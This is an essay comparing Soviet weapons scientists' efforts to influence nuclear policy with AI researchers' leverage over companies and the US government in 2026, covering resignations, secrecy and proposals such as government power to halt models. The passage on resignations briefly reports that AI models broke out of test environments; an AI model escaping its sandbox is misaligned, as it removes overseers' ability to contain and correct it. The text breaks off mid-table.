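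In one American design, lasers in orbit would burn holes in Soviet rockets as they climbed. The Soviet Union could coat the rockets to deflect the beams, put explosive mines in orbit near the laser stations, or build more missiles than the lasers could hit. Gorbachev later said that a tenth of the American investment would pay for such a response. Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze had said in 1985 that a defence was worth building only if expanding it cost less than overcoming the expansion. If Gorbachev's figure was right, the American system would cost ten times as much as the Soviet response and so fail Nitze's test.

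This became the official Soviet position, an "asymmetric response" that would counter the American system without copying it. But it didn't stop the Soviet defence industry from pursuing missile defence and space weapons. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* shows, from documents kept by a Central Committee official, that the leadership approved two huge research programmes in these fields on 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took power. The aim was to have the technology for a layered defence ready by 1995, with no commitment to deploy it. Several sceptical reviews had failed to prevent the approval, and they may even have helped the industry, since the internal ones recommended more research on beam weapons.

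That December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*, Velikhov told reporters that his country was "not getting involved in any adventures" like Reagan's. He may not have known how far the July decision went, or he may have thought that research without deployment didn't count. Either way, he had more influence over the new leader's public position than over the budget. Podvig says that worries about strategic stability played essentially no role in the July decision, because the defence industry normally didn't consider them. The Soviet Union did later concentrate on missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could counter a defence, largely as the scientists had suggested, but their access to Gorbachev did not make this happen quickly.

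### The test moratorium and the seismic stations

Gorbachev's first arms-control initiative was to stop underground nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to do the same, and extended the halt several times when Reagan refused. Khrushchev had announced a halt in 1958, an obvious precedent, so Gorbachev didn't need a physicist to suggest it. The scientists helped afterwards to make the halt more credible abroad.

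Washington opponents of a test ban said the Soviet Union could cheat by setting off a small bomb that looked like an earthquake on distant instruments, or by muffling a larger one in an enormous cavern. Some claimed a cavern could reduce the signal by a factor of 300, which von Hippel and colleagues call an exaggeration. Stations close to the test site would help with both problems, because they could record high-frequency vibrations in which even a small explosion stands out from a distant earthquake.

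Early in 1986 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev to propose private stations near both countries' test sites. The Soviet foreign ministry objected, and Cochran was ready to give up until a colleague suggested approaching the Academy instead. At the May workshop in Moscow, Velikhov took the proposal to the government over a weekend and signed an agreement. The American team reached Kazakhstan on 9 July. Velikhov says he was so confident of approval that he let them start recording a week before final permission arrived.

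The stations in Kazakhstan could detect a 10-ton chemical explosion 650 kilometres away. If muffling weakens a nuclear test's signal by the disputed factor of 300, and the signal grows roughly in proportion to the size of the explosion, a muffled 3,000-ton (3-kiloton) test would give about the same signal as a 10-ton blast. The stations would have a good chance of detecting it, though they might still miss a muffled 1-kiloton test.

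The episode fits Evangelista's account well. A ministry had blocked the idea, and one physicist whom the leader trusted got that decision reversed in a few days. Von Hippel thinks the stations had a bigger political impact than the moratorium, because they showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign monitors on its territory.

The moratorium also ended as quickly as it began. Reagan never joined it, the Soviet military wanted to test again, and on 26 February 1987 the Soviet Union set off a bomb in Kazakhstan.

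### Sakharov's advice in 1987

The same day, the Politburo, the party's highest committee, discussed a different kind of restraint. In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev had nearly agreed at Reykjavik on very deep cuts in nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep its missile-defence work within the 1972 treaty for ten years, and Reagan refused.

In January 1987, just after Sakharov returned to Moscow from exile in Gorky, his old colleague Lev Altshuler visited him. *Andrei Sakharov as a physicist in all facets of his life*, by Lev's son Boris Altshuler (2009), describes the visit. Lev said Sakharov was now on the top floor of power. Sakharov replied that he was near it, "on the other side of the window".

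On 11 February von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the federation's president, visited Sakharov at home. Stone suggested that Sakharov urge Gorbachev to ignore Reagan's programme and accept the arms cuts. He said that later presidents would find the programme too expensive and that the United States wouldn't break the treaty while cuts were under way. Sakharov had been thinking along the same lines. The KGB recorded the conversation and gave Gorbachev a partial transcript. Three days later Sakharov made his case at an international scientists' forum, where several Soviet strategists attacked it. Von Hippel repeated it in a speech to Gorbachev at the Kremlin.

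On 26 February the Politburo agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately. In December, Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated about 2,700 missiles. Gorbachev wrote in his book *Perestroika* that discussions at the forum had greatly impressed him and that he had taken the results to the Politburo. But he wrote the book partly for Western readers, and giving some of the credit to an international gathering was good diplomacy.

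Others had given Gorbachev the same advice. Von Hippel says that the day before the Politburo met, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent Gorbachev a passionate memo that argued for separating the issues, mainly because of American and European public opinion. Velikhov's group had already convinced Gorbachev that he could counter a missile defence cheaply.

Gorbachev also accepted less than Sakharov recommended. Sakharov wanted the government to stop making cuts in long-range missiles conditional on limits to American missile defence. The February decision covered only medium-range missiles, and the Soviet Union kept the condition on long-range ones until September 1989. Sakharov probably strengthened a case that was already winning, but we can't give one forum speech much credit for a policy that followed only half of its advice.

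### Economic strain and Gorbachev's own aims

Some scholars think Gorbachev would have done all this anyway. Snyder (1988) argued that Gorbachev and his allies chose ideas about strategy that suited their domestic programme. They wanted a cheaper military, more trade and calmer relations with the West, and the armed forces had lost much of their political power. The political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth later put more weight on economics, arguing that the new ideas spread because the Soviet Union could no longer afford the old strategy. In their view the country was falling behind, its military burden was too heavy, and its isolation from international production made the decline worse.

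The economic explanation convincingly accounts for the general direction of policy. A leader with a stagnant economy had good reason to want a cheaper arms race, whatever Velikhov told him. The explanation also fits the record of earlier leaders, who accepted scientists' advice when it served their own purposes.

The economy explains the timing and details less well. It was in much the same state in October 1986, when Gorbachev let the Reykjavik deal fail over missile defence, as in February 1987, when he gave up part of the condition. Something else changed his mind. It may have been the advice, but American politics had also changed. In November 1986 the Democrats won control of the Senate, which made Congress less likely to fund Reagan's full programme. A shortage of money also doesn't explain why Gorbachev let foreign seismologists into Kazakhstan, or why he approved large research programmes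 in July 1985.

Gorbachev needed the physicists to tell him whether a concession was safe. He could see that the arms race was expensive, but he couldn't judge whether coatings and decoys would defeat a laser. A general who wanted more money would have given him a different answer. Most plausibly, economic strain and his own aims made him want agreements, while scientists made some of them look less dangerous and probably brought them about sooner, though nobody can say by how much. Most of the people who tell this story, including Velikhov, Sagdeev, Cochran and von Hippel, took part in it, so they may give too much weight to the meetings they attended.

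### The American government's replies in 2026

Executives of American AI companies have asked their government for restraint. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed with him.

President Trump answered within two days. According to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026), he wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On this view, safety should depend on one leader. Later that month he promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

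Trump did sign a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

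The accord gave the executives a small part of what they had asked for. An outside auditor resembles Amodei's evaluators. The companies' willingness to sign made the concession easy for Trump, who gave up none of his own freedom to act. The promises may still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. It could pursue a company that advertised its auditor and then ignored the findings, though that would depend on the commission's leaders, whom Trump appoints.

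Some officials had already questioned the companies' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to bend the rules in its own favor. Large firms can afford compliance costs that would ruin a start-up, so the accusation isn't absurd. Khrushchev could tell Sakharov to leave politics to the specialists, but he couldn't accuse him of having a financial interest in the policies he recommended. Employees who own shares in an AI company are open to the same suspicion as their managers, though a researcher who sold the shares and moved to a government laboratory would be less open to it.

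On 30 November Amodei went further and called on Congress to require risk assessments and testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and to let the government halt a model that had become too powerful to contain easily. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train later ones, in case the technology began to improve itself faster than people could manage, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he still rejected a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

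A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay arguing for limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people. They warned that people might not be able to control a system vastly beyond their understanding, even if it was perfectly aligned, meaning that it reliably did what people wanted.

These executives had much better access to the leader than most Soviet scientists did. They had signed a document with him and could count on press coverage of anything they wrote. But Trump had good reasons of his own to refuse binding limits, including competition with China, and he had publicly committed to speed. He could change his mind after a serious accident, and policy can then change quickly, as it did under Gorbachev. But researchers have little control over when a leader changes his mind.

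### One leader or many institutions

Amodei addressed his proposals to Congress. The Business Times says that sweeping Democratic victories in the November midterm elections, together with public worry about AI, had made safety legislation more likely. The new members take their seats in January 2027. Even then, overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them.

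Congress can get around this problem by putting a disputed measure in a bill the president wants to sign. Lawmakers were already negotiating to add three limits on AI technology exports, all supported by Amodei, to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of 2026. The same method ended American nuclear testing. The House voted in August 1986 to stop tests above 1 kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same, but the Senate took six more years to accept a halt. President George H. W. Bush disliked the final measure but signed it in October 1992 because the bill also paid for a giant physics project in Texas, his home state.

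The two countries dealt with several similar requests in the 1980s, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Request | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Let foreign seismologists work near a test site | Under two months after the agreement of May 1986 | About two years after the agreement |
| Stop underground nuclear tests | Gorbachev stopped them in August 1985; tests resumed in February 1987 | Congress forced a halt in 1992; no test since |
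| Stop testing anti-satellite weapons | Moratorium from August 1983, still in force in 1989 | Congress cut off money for tests against targets in space in 1985, but had lifted the ban by 1989 |

The Soviet government was faster each time, as one would expect from Evangelista's argument, but its decisions were not always shorter-lived. Its halt to nuclear tests lasted eighteen months, while the American one has lasted more than thirty years. But the Soviet moratorium on anti-satellite tests survived two changes of leader and outlasted the American ban. That moratorium was narrower than it looked, because work on a new anti-satellite rocket for fighter aircraft continued. The 1980s therefore support the claim about speed better than the claim that a leader's favours are short-lived.

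Speed could matter more for AI. Less than six years passed between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and Amodei's request for a law. If Congress took six years to agree on a waiting period for AI training, it might be regulating systems that were no longer in use.

Having more institutions also makes it easier for researchers to obstruct the government but harder for them to get a new law passed. A new law has to get through the House, the Senate and the president, and then probably survive a challenge in court. But persuading just one of these institutions can be enough to obstruct something the government is doing. Suppose four institutions each have a 20 percent chance of agreeing with the researchers and decide independently. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent, while the chance that all four agree is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. Real institutions are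 not independent, since party loyalty connects them, but obstructing would still be much easier than legislating.

This could make a nationalized project easier to restrain than a private one in one respect. A private laboratory is funded by investors, so it can carry on if Congress does nothing. A government laboratory regularly needs Congress to approve new money, and either house can refuse. Senator Sam Nunn used that power in 1987, when he told Reagan that Congress would cut missile-defence funding deeply if the administration reinterpreted the 1972 treaty to allow tests in space. Researchers in a government AI project could hope for a similar ally in Congress, if they were allowed to talk to legislators.

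Courts are more useful for protecting researchers and their employers than for slowing the work. Anthropic persuaded a judge that the Pentagon had punished it for its speech. A judge is unlikely to order the Pentagon to train its models more slowly unless Congress has passed a law requiring it.

### What secrecy would remove

American secrecy would leave most of these institutions in place but keep many of the people in them from learning what they needed to know. Members of Congress don't need a clearance, but the executive branch tells many of them little about its most sensitive programmes. For some secret military programmes, the defence secretary can waive the usual report and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. A researcher's evidence might reach those few people, who would then have to persuade their colleagues to cut the budget without telling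 them why.

This has happened with a technology of similar importance. In 1944 officials told a few congressional leaders about the atomic bomb, and Congress funded it although most members did not know what the money was for. Nobody in the laboratories could have asked the rest of Congress to attach conditions.

Secrecy also makes it hard to challenge the government in court. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over government wiretapping whose plaintiffs included lawyers and journalists. Because the targets were secret, the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their calls. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which sometimes ends the case.

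Secrecy would probably damage informal contacts most. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide, attended a workshop in Moscow and then helped prepare the House's 1986 measure against testing. The seismologists could publish their results, and Velikhov's committee could study Reagan's programme because American magazines described it. But when members of the Soviet Academy discussed missile defence in the spring of 1983, secrecy rules stopped even them from giving all their arguments, Velikhov says. Scientists in a classified AI project would need permission from the officials they hoped to influence before they could compare notes with Chinese researchers, publish a test result or invite a congressional aide to watch an experiment.

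American researchers could still talk to the president if their work were classified, because he can hear any secret. They would therefore depend on him more than they do now, and only a few would ever meet him. Velikhov and Sagdeev could act as go-betweens because they held public posts and knew foreigners. An AI researcher at a closed site would be more like Khariton's physicists, who relied on their director to speak for them.

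## Refusing, resigning and emigrating

Scientists who can't change a leader's mind can still stop working for him. A Soviet weapons scientist could decline a task, move into other research or flee the country. The state could also remove him, which outsiders might mistake for a resignation. Four cases between 1945 and 1989 cover these possibilities, and only the defection visibly affected policy.

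| Scientist | What happened | Cost to him | Effect on weapons policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyotr Kapitsa | Asked to leave the bomb project in 1945; Stalin removed him from it, then from his institute | More than eight years without his institute | None found |
| Lev Landau | Declined further weapons work after Stalin's death | Continued surveillance and travel limits | None found |
| Yakov Zeldovich | Left the weapons laboratory for astrophysics in the 1960s | No travel to the West until 1982 | None found |
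| Vladimir Pasechnik | Defected to Britain in 1989 | Exile | Western pressure on Soviet and Russian leaders |

### Kapitsa's letters against Beria

Kapitsa lost his best chance to leave in 1934, eleven years before he joined the bomb project. After thirteen years in Cambridge, he visited the Soviet Union and officials refused to let him go back. Another physicist, George Gamow, had recently stayed abroad after a conference, and Holloway suggests in The New York Review of Books that Stalin may have held Kapitsa in retaliation. Kozhevnikov (also spelled Kojevnikov), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (1991), thinks officials may simply have expected Kapitsa to stay abroad too. On either account, Gamow's departure probably made it harder for Kapitsa to leave.

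Kapitsa argued that he couldn't continue his research without better equipment. The government valued him enough as a physicist to found an institute for him in Moscow and buy his apparatus from Cambridge, but it didn't let him leave the country.

On 3 October 1945, a few weeks after joining the committee that ran the bomb project, Kapitsa complained to Stalin about Beria's rudeness and asked to leave. Stalin didn't answer. On 25 November Kapitsa wrote again, comparing Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He wanted to look for a cheaper and quicker route to the bomb than the American one, and proposed requiring a scientist's signature on administrators' orders. He wrote that he was responsible for the work but had no power over it, and again asked to leave.

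Kozhevnikov suspects Kapitsa's resignation was partly a bid for control. Kapitsa didn't object to building a bomb, and he seems to have thought he could run the project better than the people in charge. Stalin released him that December. Beria later asked permission to arrest him. Stalin refused but promised to remove him.

An expert commission had just reported favourably on Kapitsa's method of producing industrial oxygen. The government ordered a wider review that included three engineers whom Kapitsa considered his opponents, and a month later it received a much more critical report. In August 1946 Stalin dismissed Kapitsa from his institute and the oxygen agency he ran. Kapitsa did research at his country house and got the institute back in January 1955. There is no sign that Stalin adopted any of Kapitsa's proposals for the bomb.

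Kapitsa did not consistently refuse military research. During his disgrace he worked on energy beams for shooting down aircraft and missiles. But he refused when Khrushchev asked him to do something of military significance. According to Khrushchev's memoirs, excerpted in Time, Kapitsa replied that scientists, like artists, want other people to talk about their work.

In another excerpt, Time's *Troubles with Intellectuals*, Khrushchev admits that he was upset but adds that Stalin would have reacted very differently. When Kapitsa asked to travel abroad, the leadership made him wait because it feared he would let slip how few atomic weapons the country had. He didn't visit Western Europe until 1965, the year after Khrushchev lost power.

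### Landau and Zeldovich

Scientists could decline more easily before the state had settled on them. Sakharov twice rejected attempts to recruit him away from his institute, in 1946 and 1947. In 1948 the government put him in a group working on the hydrogen bomb, and sakharov.space quotes him as recalling that "nobody bothered to ask my consent".

Landau, the leading theorist at Kapitsa's old institute, had spent a year in prison before the war. A KGB report of December 1957, which the Bukovsky Archive published in an unverified translation, contains informers' accounts of his views. By their account, in 1952 he was determined to do as little weapons work as possible, but thought that anyone refusing it should be very careful. In January 1953, at the height of the antisemitic campaign, he reportedly told a friend that he would do only pure science if he weren't Jewish, and that secret projects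 gave him "some influence".

Stalin died two months later. Isaak Khalatnikov, the colleague who took over from Landau, recalled him saying that he was no longer afraid and would do no more work on nuclear weapons. In March 1955 the minister for nuclear weapons, Avraami Zavenyagin, invited Landau back. Landau quickly convinced the meeting that he shouldn't do secret work. He agreed to talk about it occasionally, but afterwards told an informer that there would be no talks.

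The KGB thought he had withdrawn partly because he wanted to travel abroad. If so, withdrawing didn't work. In February 1957 he still expected officials to keep him from a conference in England, and someone close to him warned that he might not come back.

The state could be polite to Landau because it already had what it most needed from him. According to *Landau, Sakharov, and thermonuclear instabilities* (2019), a blog post that quotes a book on Sakharov, Landau's group devised a new way to calculate a thermonuclear explosion. Older methods would have taken years. A rival group of mathematicians denied that the problem the method solved existed, until the general in charge ordered them to adopt it. The rival group could then use the method without Landau, and the two-stage hydrogen bomb exploded eight months after he had turned the minister down.

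Zeldovich left the Installation in 1963, after about fifteen years there, and made a second career in Moscow studying black holes and the early universe. He was changing subjects more than protesting. The physics of very hot, dense matter applies to stars as well as bombs, and the government still paid him for his research. He kept his honours, and younger designers continued his weapons work. If Hargittai is right about the 1967 suicide note, Zeldovich wrote it four years after leaving, so leaving had given him no better way to influence the use of the weapons he had helped to build.

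### Pasechnik's defection

Vladimir Pasechnik directed an institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat. This network of supposedly civilian laboratories developed biological weapons, although the Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty that bans them. In October 1989 Pasechnik travelled to France on business, contacted the British embassy and defected. The journalist David Hoffman tells the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Pasechnik revealed a programme perhaps ten times larger than Western governments had suspected, including work to make plague resistant to antibiotics.

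Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev's government in 1990, and their experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991. Soviet officials denied having an offensive programme. In 1992, after the Soviet Union dissolved, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered its end. The US government still doubts that Russia has fully complied.

Pasechnik achieved more by leaving than any of the physicists did, because what he told the British changed what foreign governments knew and therefore what they demanded. Biopreparat could not undo that disclosure by appointing another director. Even so, the programme continued for more than two years after he defected. An American researcher who gave a foreign state secrets from a classified AI project could face life in prison.

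### When a threat to leave works

An employer has a reason to give way to a threat of resignation when:

**chance that staff really leave × loss if they do > cost of giving way**

The chance that researchers will leave depends largely on whether they have somewhere to go. The state's loss if they leave depends on how hard they are to replace and on what they take with them. If either the chance or the loss is close to zero, threatening to leave gives them little leverage.

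The OpenAI revolt of November 2023 met both conditions. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, which said it would match their pay, so the board stood to lose nearly all of the company's staff. To avoid this, it had to reinstate Sam Altman and replace most of its own members.

But staff can't force an employer to give in if it is willing to lose them. Their letter claimed that the board had told managers that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". The directors eventually gave way, but a government that thought a project dangerous or unnecessary might let its researchers leave.

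Kapitsa's threat to resign failed because he could not work as a physicist elsewhere without the state's permission, and Kurchatov was already running the project. The state also could not give in without letting scientists overrule Beria. Landau and Zeldovich had other work to go to, but they left the project so late that the state lost little.

### Resignations from AI companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

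Jacob Coxon gave up stock when he resigned from Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that employees had to stay six months before any of their shares vested, and he left after four. He could therefore say that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which partly answers the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. His resignation was a warning rather than a disclosure of wrongdoing, because he was worried about what the company would do as the pressure grew.

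The effects of Coxon's resignation are hard to identify. Senator Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after the resignation, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused some evaluations that summer, after their models broke out of test environments. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that by mid-November both companies had new flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In late November Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model, but there is no evidence that Coxon's departure influenced the delay.

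Anthropic probably lost little research when a new employee resigned. His resignation mattered mainly as a way to get attention, and he could resign because no secrecy law stopped him.

Other departures had clearer results, though not always the results the leavers wanted:

- In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies.
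- The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, partly over safety. OpenAI lost some of its best researchers, but the world gained a second company racing to build the most advanced model.
- Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI dissolved their team within days.
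- Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. *Vox* exposed these agreements in May, and OpenAI released former employees from them and let people keep their vested shares.

Kokotajlo achieved the clearest change in company policy, but it affected the terms on which people leave OpenAI, not what it builds. The Google staff changed their employer's decision but not the state's. None of these departures is a good example of leverage over a government.

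Departures can also weaken the people who remain. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Those who stayed had fewer colleagues to back them up if they wanted to object to a release.

### Leaving a government project

A single government programme would leave researchers nowhere else in the United States to build frontier models. The Soviet physicists could at least move to a large programme of open research. AI researchers might have less open research to move to, because methods for training a powerful model are useful in almost any other AI work, and a worried government might classify those methods in universities too.

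Researchers who resigned would still be bound by secrecy duties. Coxon could describe the mood inside two companies, and colleagues could publicly confirm or dispute his account. A former member of a classified project could still say that the work frightened him, but he would have to submit his post for review and leave out the details that might persuade anyone. OpenAI dropped its agreements against criticism because they were embarrassing, but embarrassment is unlikely to make the government drop the espionage laws.

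China already limits some AI researchers' travel. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or that the Americans would detain them as bargaining chips. In March 2025, *The Information* reported that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that China had stopped two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. These reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside China knows how many people the limits cover. But they fit the Soviet pattern, in which the state feared both losing scientists and having them reveal secrets.

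American limits on leaving are milder. People with security clearances must report private foreign trips in advance and normally need approval. The government can revoke a passport on national security grounds, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1981 in the case of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing agents. It can also bring charges against people who sell restricted skills abroad. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to resolve charges over hacking work for the United Arab Emirates. A cleared AI researcher could probably emigrate, but might not be able to work on AI abroad.

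### Researchers who could not get a clearance

Many researchers would never get the chance to refuse, because they are not American citizens. Harris and Harris (2025) say in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Chinese nationals make up "a large fraction" of frontier researchers in American laboratories, but give no number. The think tank MacroPolo studied papers accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that, among the top researchers at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. In mid-2025, Meta hired eleven researchers for its new superintelligence laboratory, all of them immigrants and seven of them from China.

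Where researchers took their first degree is only a rough guide to their citizenship, since many who studied abroad have become Americans. MacroPolo's figures are also four years old and include universities. Even if half of the 63 percent who studied abroad are now citizens, a strict citizenship rule would exclude about 31 percent of the researchers. By the delay formula used earlier, losing 30 percent of a team delays its work by about four months if people must still do most of it, so the government would be imposing on itself the same loss as a large strike.

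Officials might decide that the drawbacks of this were too great. Agencies can give non-citizens with rare skills limited access to classified information, and the Manhattan Project relied heavily on foreigners. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. Officials today would hesitate because Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, passed the bomb's design to Moscow.

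If the government accepted the loss, researchers would learn that it valued secrecy more than several months of progress. A threat to resign would then look weak if the resignation would cause a shorter delay than that.

Excluded researchers could also strengthen a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The US government withdrew his security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communism, kept him in the country for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. Some foreign AI researchers who lost their jobs this way would have few reasons to refuse a good offer from China.

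### Staying for influence

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's posts that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Although Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger, he did not resign with him.

Coxon explained why colleagues stayed in posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but expect nobody else to act responsibly, so they think they must get there first. He considered this an arrogant gamble for a private company. He urged researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions rather than carry on because the technology was coming anyway.

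The best argument for staying is that somebody else will take the job, so the project loses only the difference between what the two people would contribute. Stalin replaced Kapitsa with Anatoly Aleksandrov, and theorists at Kapitsa's former institute went on to do calculations for the first Soviet thermonuclear bomb. If the replacement cares less about safety, a resignation could make the project considerably more dangerous while slowing it only slightly.

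Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy, made large concessions based on this reasoning. He carried out the measures against geneticists, although his own brother, a famous geneticist, had died in prison. He also wrote a speech attacking physicists. The earliest draft blamed nobody by name, but he repeatedly rewrote it, conceding more as the organizers demanded. In September 1946 he helped remove Kapitsa from his institute, and a year later he privately asked another institute to give Kapitsa a job. Kozhevnikov thinks a more naive or more principled man in Vavilov's place might have done Soviet science more harm. That may be true, but the geneticists whose laboratories Vavilov closed could reasonably disagree.

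Vavilov used his position to protect people and institutions. That argument for staying is weaker for someone whose main contribution is to the weapon itself. Landau resolved to do as little as he could, but his work still contributed to the hydrogen bomb, and the state made him a Hero of Socialist Labour for it. Officials can likewise use an AI researcher's solution to a hard training problem, whatever misgivings the researcher had.

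How much a person gains by staying therefore depends on the job. A researcher who decides whether a model passes a safety test has a chance to influence its use if executives or officials take the result seriously. Someone who speeds up training mainly makes the model more powerful, and would need a lot of influence elsewhere to make up for that. People in both positions tend to overestimate their influence, because believing they have it gives them a reason to keep an interesting and well-paid job. A researcher who stays for influence should be able to point to a decision that their influence changed.

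State control would make staying less useful and leaving harder, so researchers would have the most freedom before they joined, while they still had other offers and knew no secrets. Any who wanted to set conditions would have to do it then, preferably together, since the government could replace one reluctant recruit much more easily than a few hundred.

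## Speaking out in public

Scientists who get nowhere with officials can take their case to the public. Sakharov did so in 1968 and lost his job at the Installation. In 1980 the government exiled him from Moscow. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed a secret weapons programme in 1992 and went to prison. In 2026 well over a thousand employees of AI companies signed open letters about their work, and others talked to a reporter anonymously.

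Some of those who spoke out, such as Sakharov, argued from facts anyone could look up, while others, such as Mirzayanov, disclosed new information. Secrecy law treats disclosure very differently from argument based on public facts, which matters a great deal for AI researchers under state control.

### Sakharov's essay of 1968

Sakharov wrote *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom* in early 1968. He urged the Soviet Union and the United States to end the arms race and gradually adopt the best features of each other's systems. He also called for an amnesty for political prisoners and a law to end arbitrary censorship. The party leadership had refused to let him publish on missile defence the year before, so he drew on an article that the American physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe had just written for *Scientific American*. This let him discuss the subject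 without revealing secrets.

Unofficial copies of the essay spread through the Soviet Union, and a Dutch newspaper printed it in July. The political scientist Walter Clemens, writing for the think tank CEPA, recounts that censors ordered Sakharov to disown it and he refused. *The New York Times* published it on 22 July. Sakharov lost his security clearance and had to leave the Installation. About a year later he returned to the Moscow physics institute where he had worked before the bomb, in a much more junior post.

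Sakharov also lost his access to officials. Before 1968 he could telephone a minister or write to the leadership and expect a reply, even if it was a refusal. In March 1971 he sent Brezhnev a long memorandum on reform and asked to discuss it. He waited more than a year for an answer, then made the text public. He also no longer knew what weapons the government was planning, so he could not have objected to a particular test as he had in 1962.

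In exchange he gained a very large audience. According to publishers' statistics cited in his memoirs, more than 18 million copies of the essay were printed worldwide within two years. In 1975 he won the Nobel Peace Prize, which his wife, Yelena Bonner, accepted for him because the government would not let him travel to Oslo. Clemens says Sakharov wrote appeals for more than 200 prisoners. His earlier career helped, because officials could not easily call a man with three gold medals for weapons work ignorant about defence.

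Sakharov's former colleagues did not defend him publicly. In August 1973 *Pravda* printed a letter from 40 members of the Academy of Sciences condemning his statements. Khariton, who had protected Altshuler from Beria, signed it. Refusing would have lost him some of the goodwill he relied on to protect his laboratory, so his signature is weak evidence of what he thought of Sakharov.

### Exile and return

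In January 1980 Sakharov condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in interviews with Western reporters. He told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that the Olympic Committee should refuse to hold that summer's Games in Moscow unless the troops withdrew. On 22 January KGB officers detained him on his way to work and flew him into exile in Gorky, an industrial city closed to foreigners. According to Sakharov.space's *Chapter 6. In Exile*, he faced no charge or trial, and the exile had no fixed length. The government also took away his medals.

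He could leave his flat, but KGB officers followed him everywhere. A policeman guarded the door around the clock, he had no telephone, and the authorities confiscated his mail and jammed foreign radio stations. Although he was the country's most famous dissident, for four years he reached the public largely through Bonner, who was still free to travel and carried his articles and statements to Moscow on more than 100 trips. In August 1984 a court convicted her of spreading falsehoods about the Soviet system and confined her to Gorky as well. Hardly any reliable news of the couple got out after that.

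After taking power, Gorbachev left Sakharov in exile for another 21 months. In October 1986 Sakharov wrote to him asking to come home and offering to speak publicly only in exceptional cases. On 15 December workmen installed a telephone in Sakharov's flat, and the next day Gorbachev rang to tell him he could return to Moscow.

Several things that Sakharov had asked for did eventually happen:

| Request | When he made it publicly | What happened | Delay |
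|---|---|---|---|
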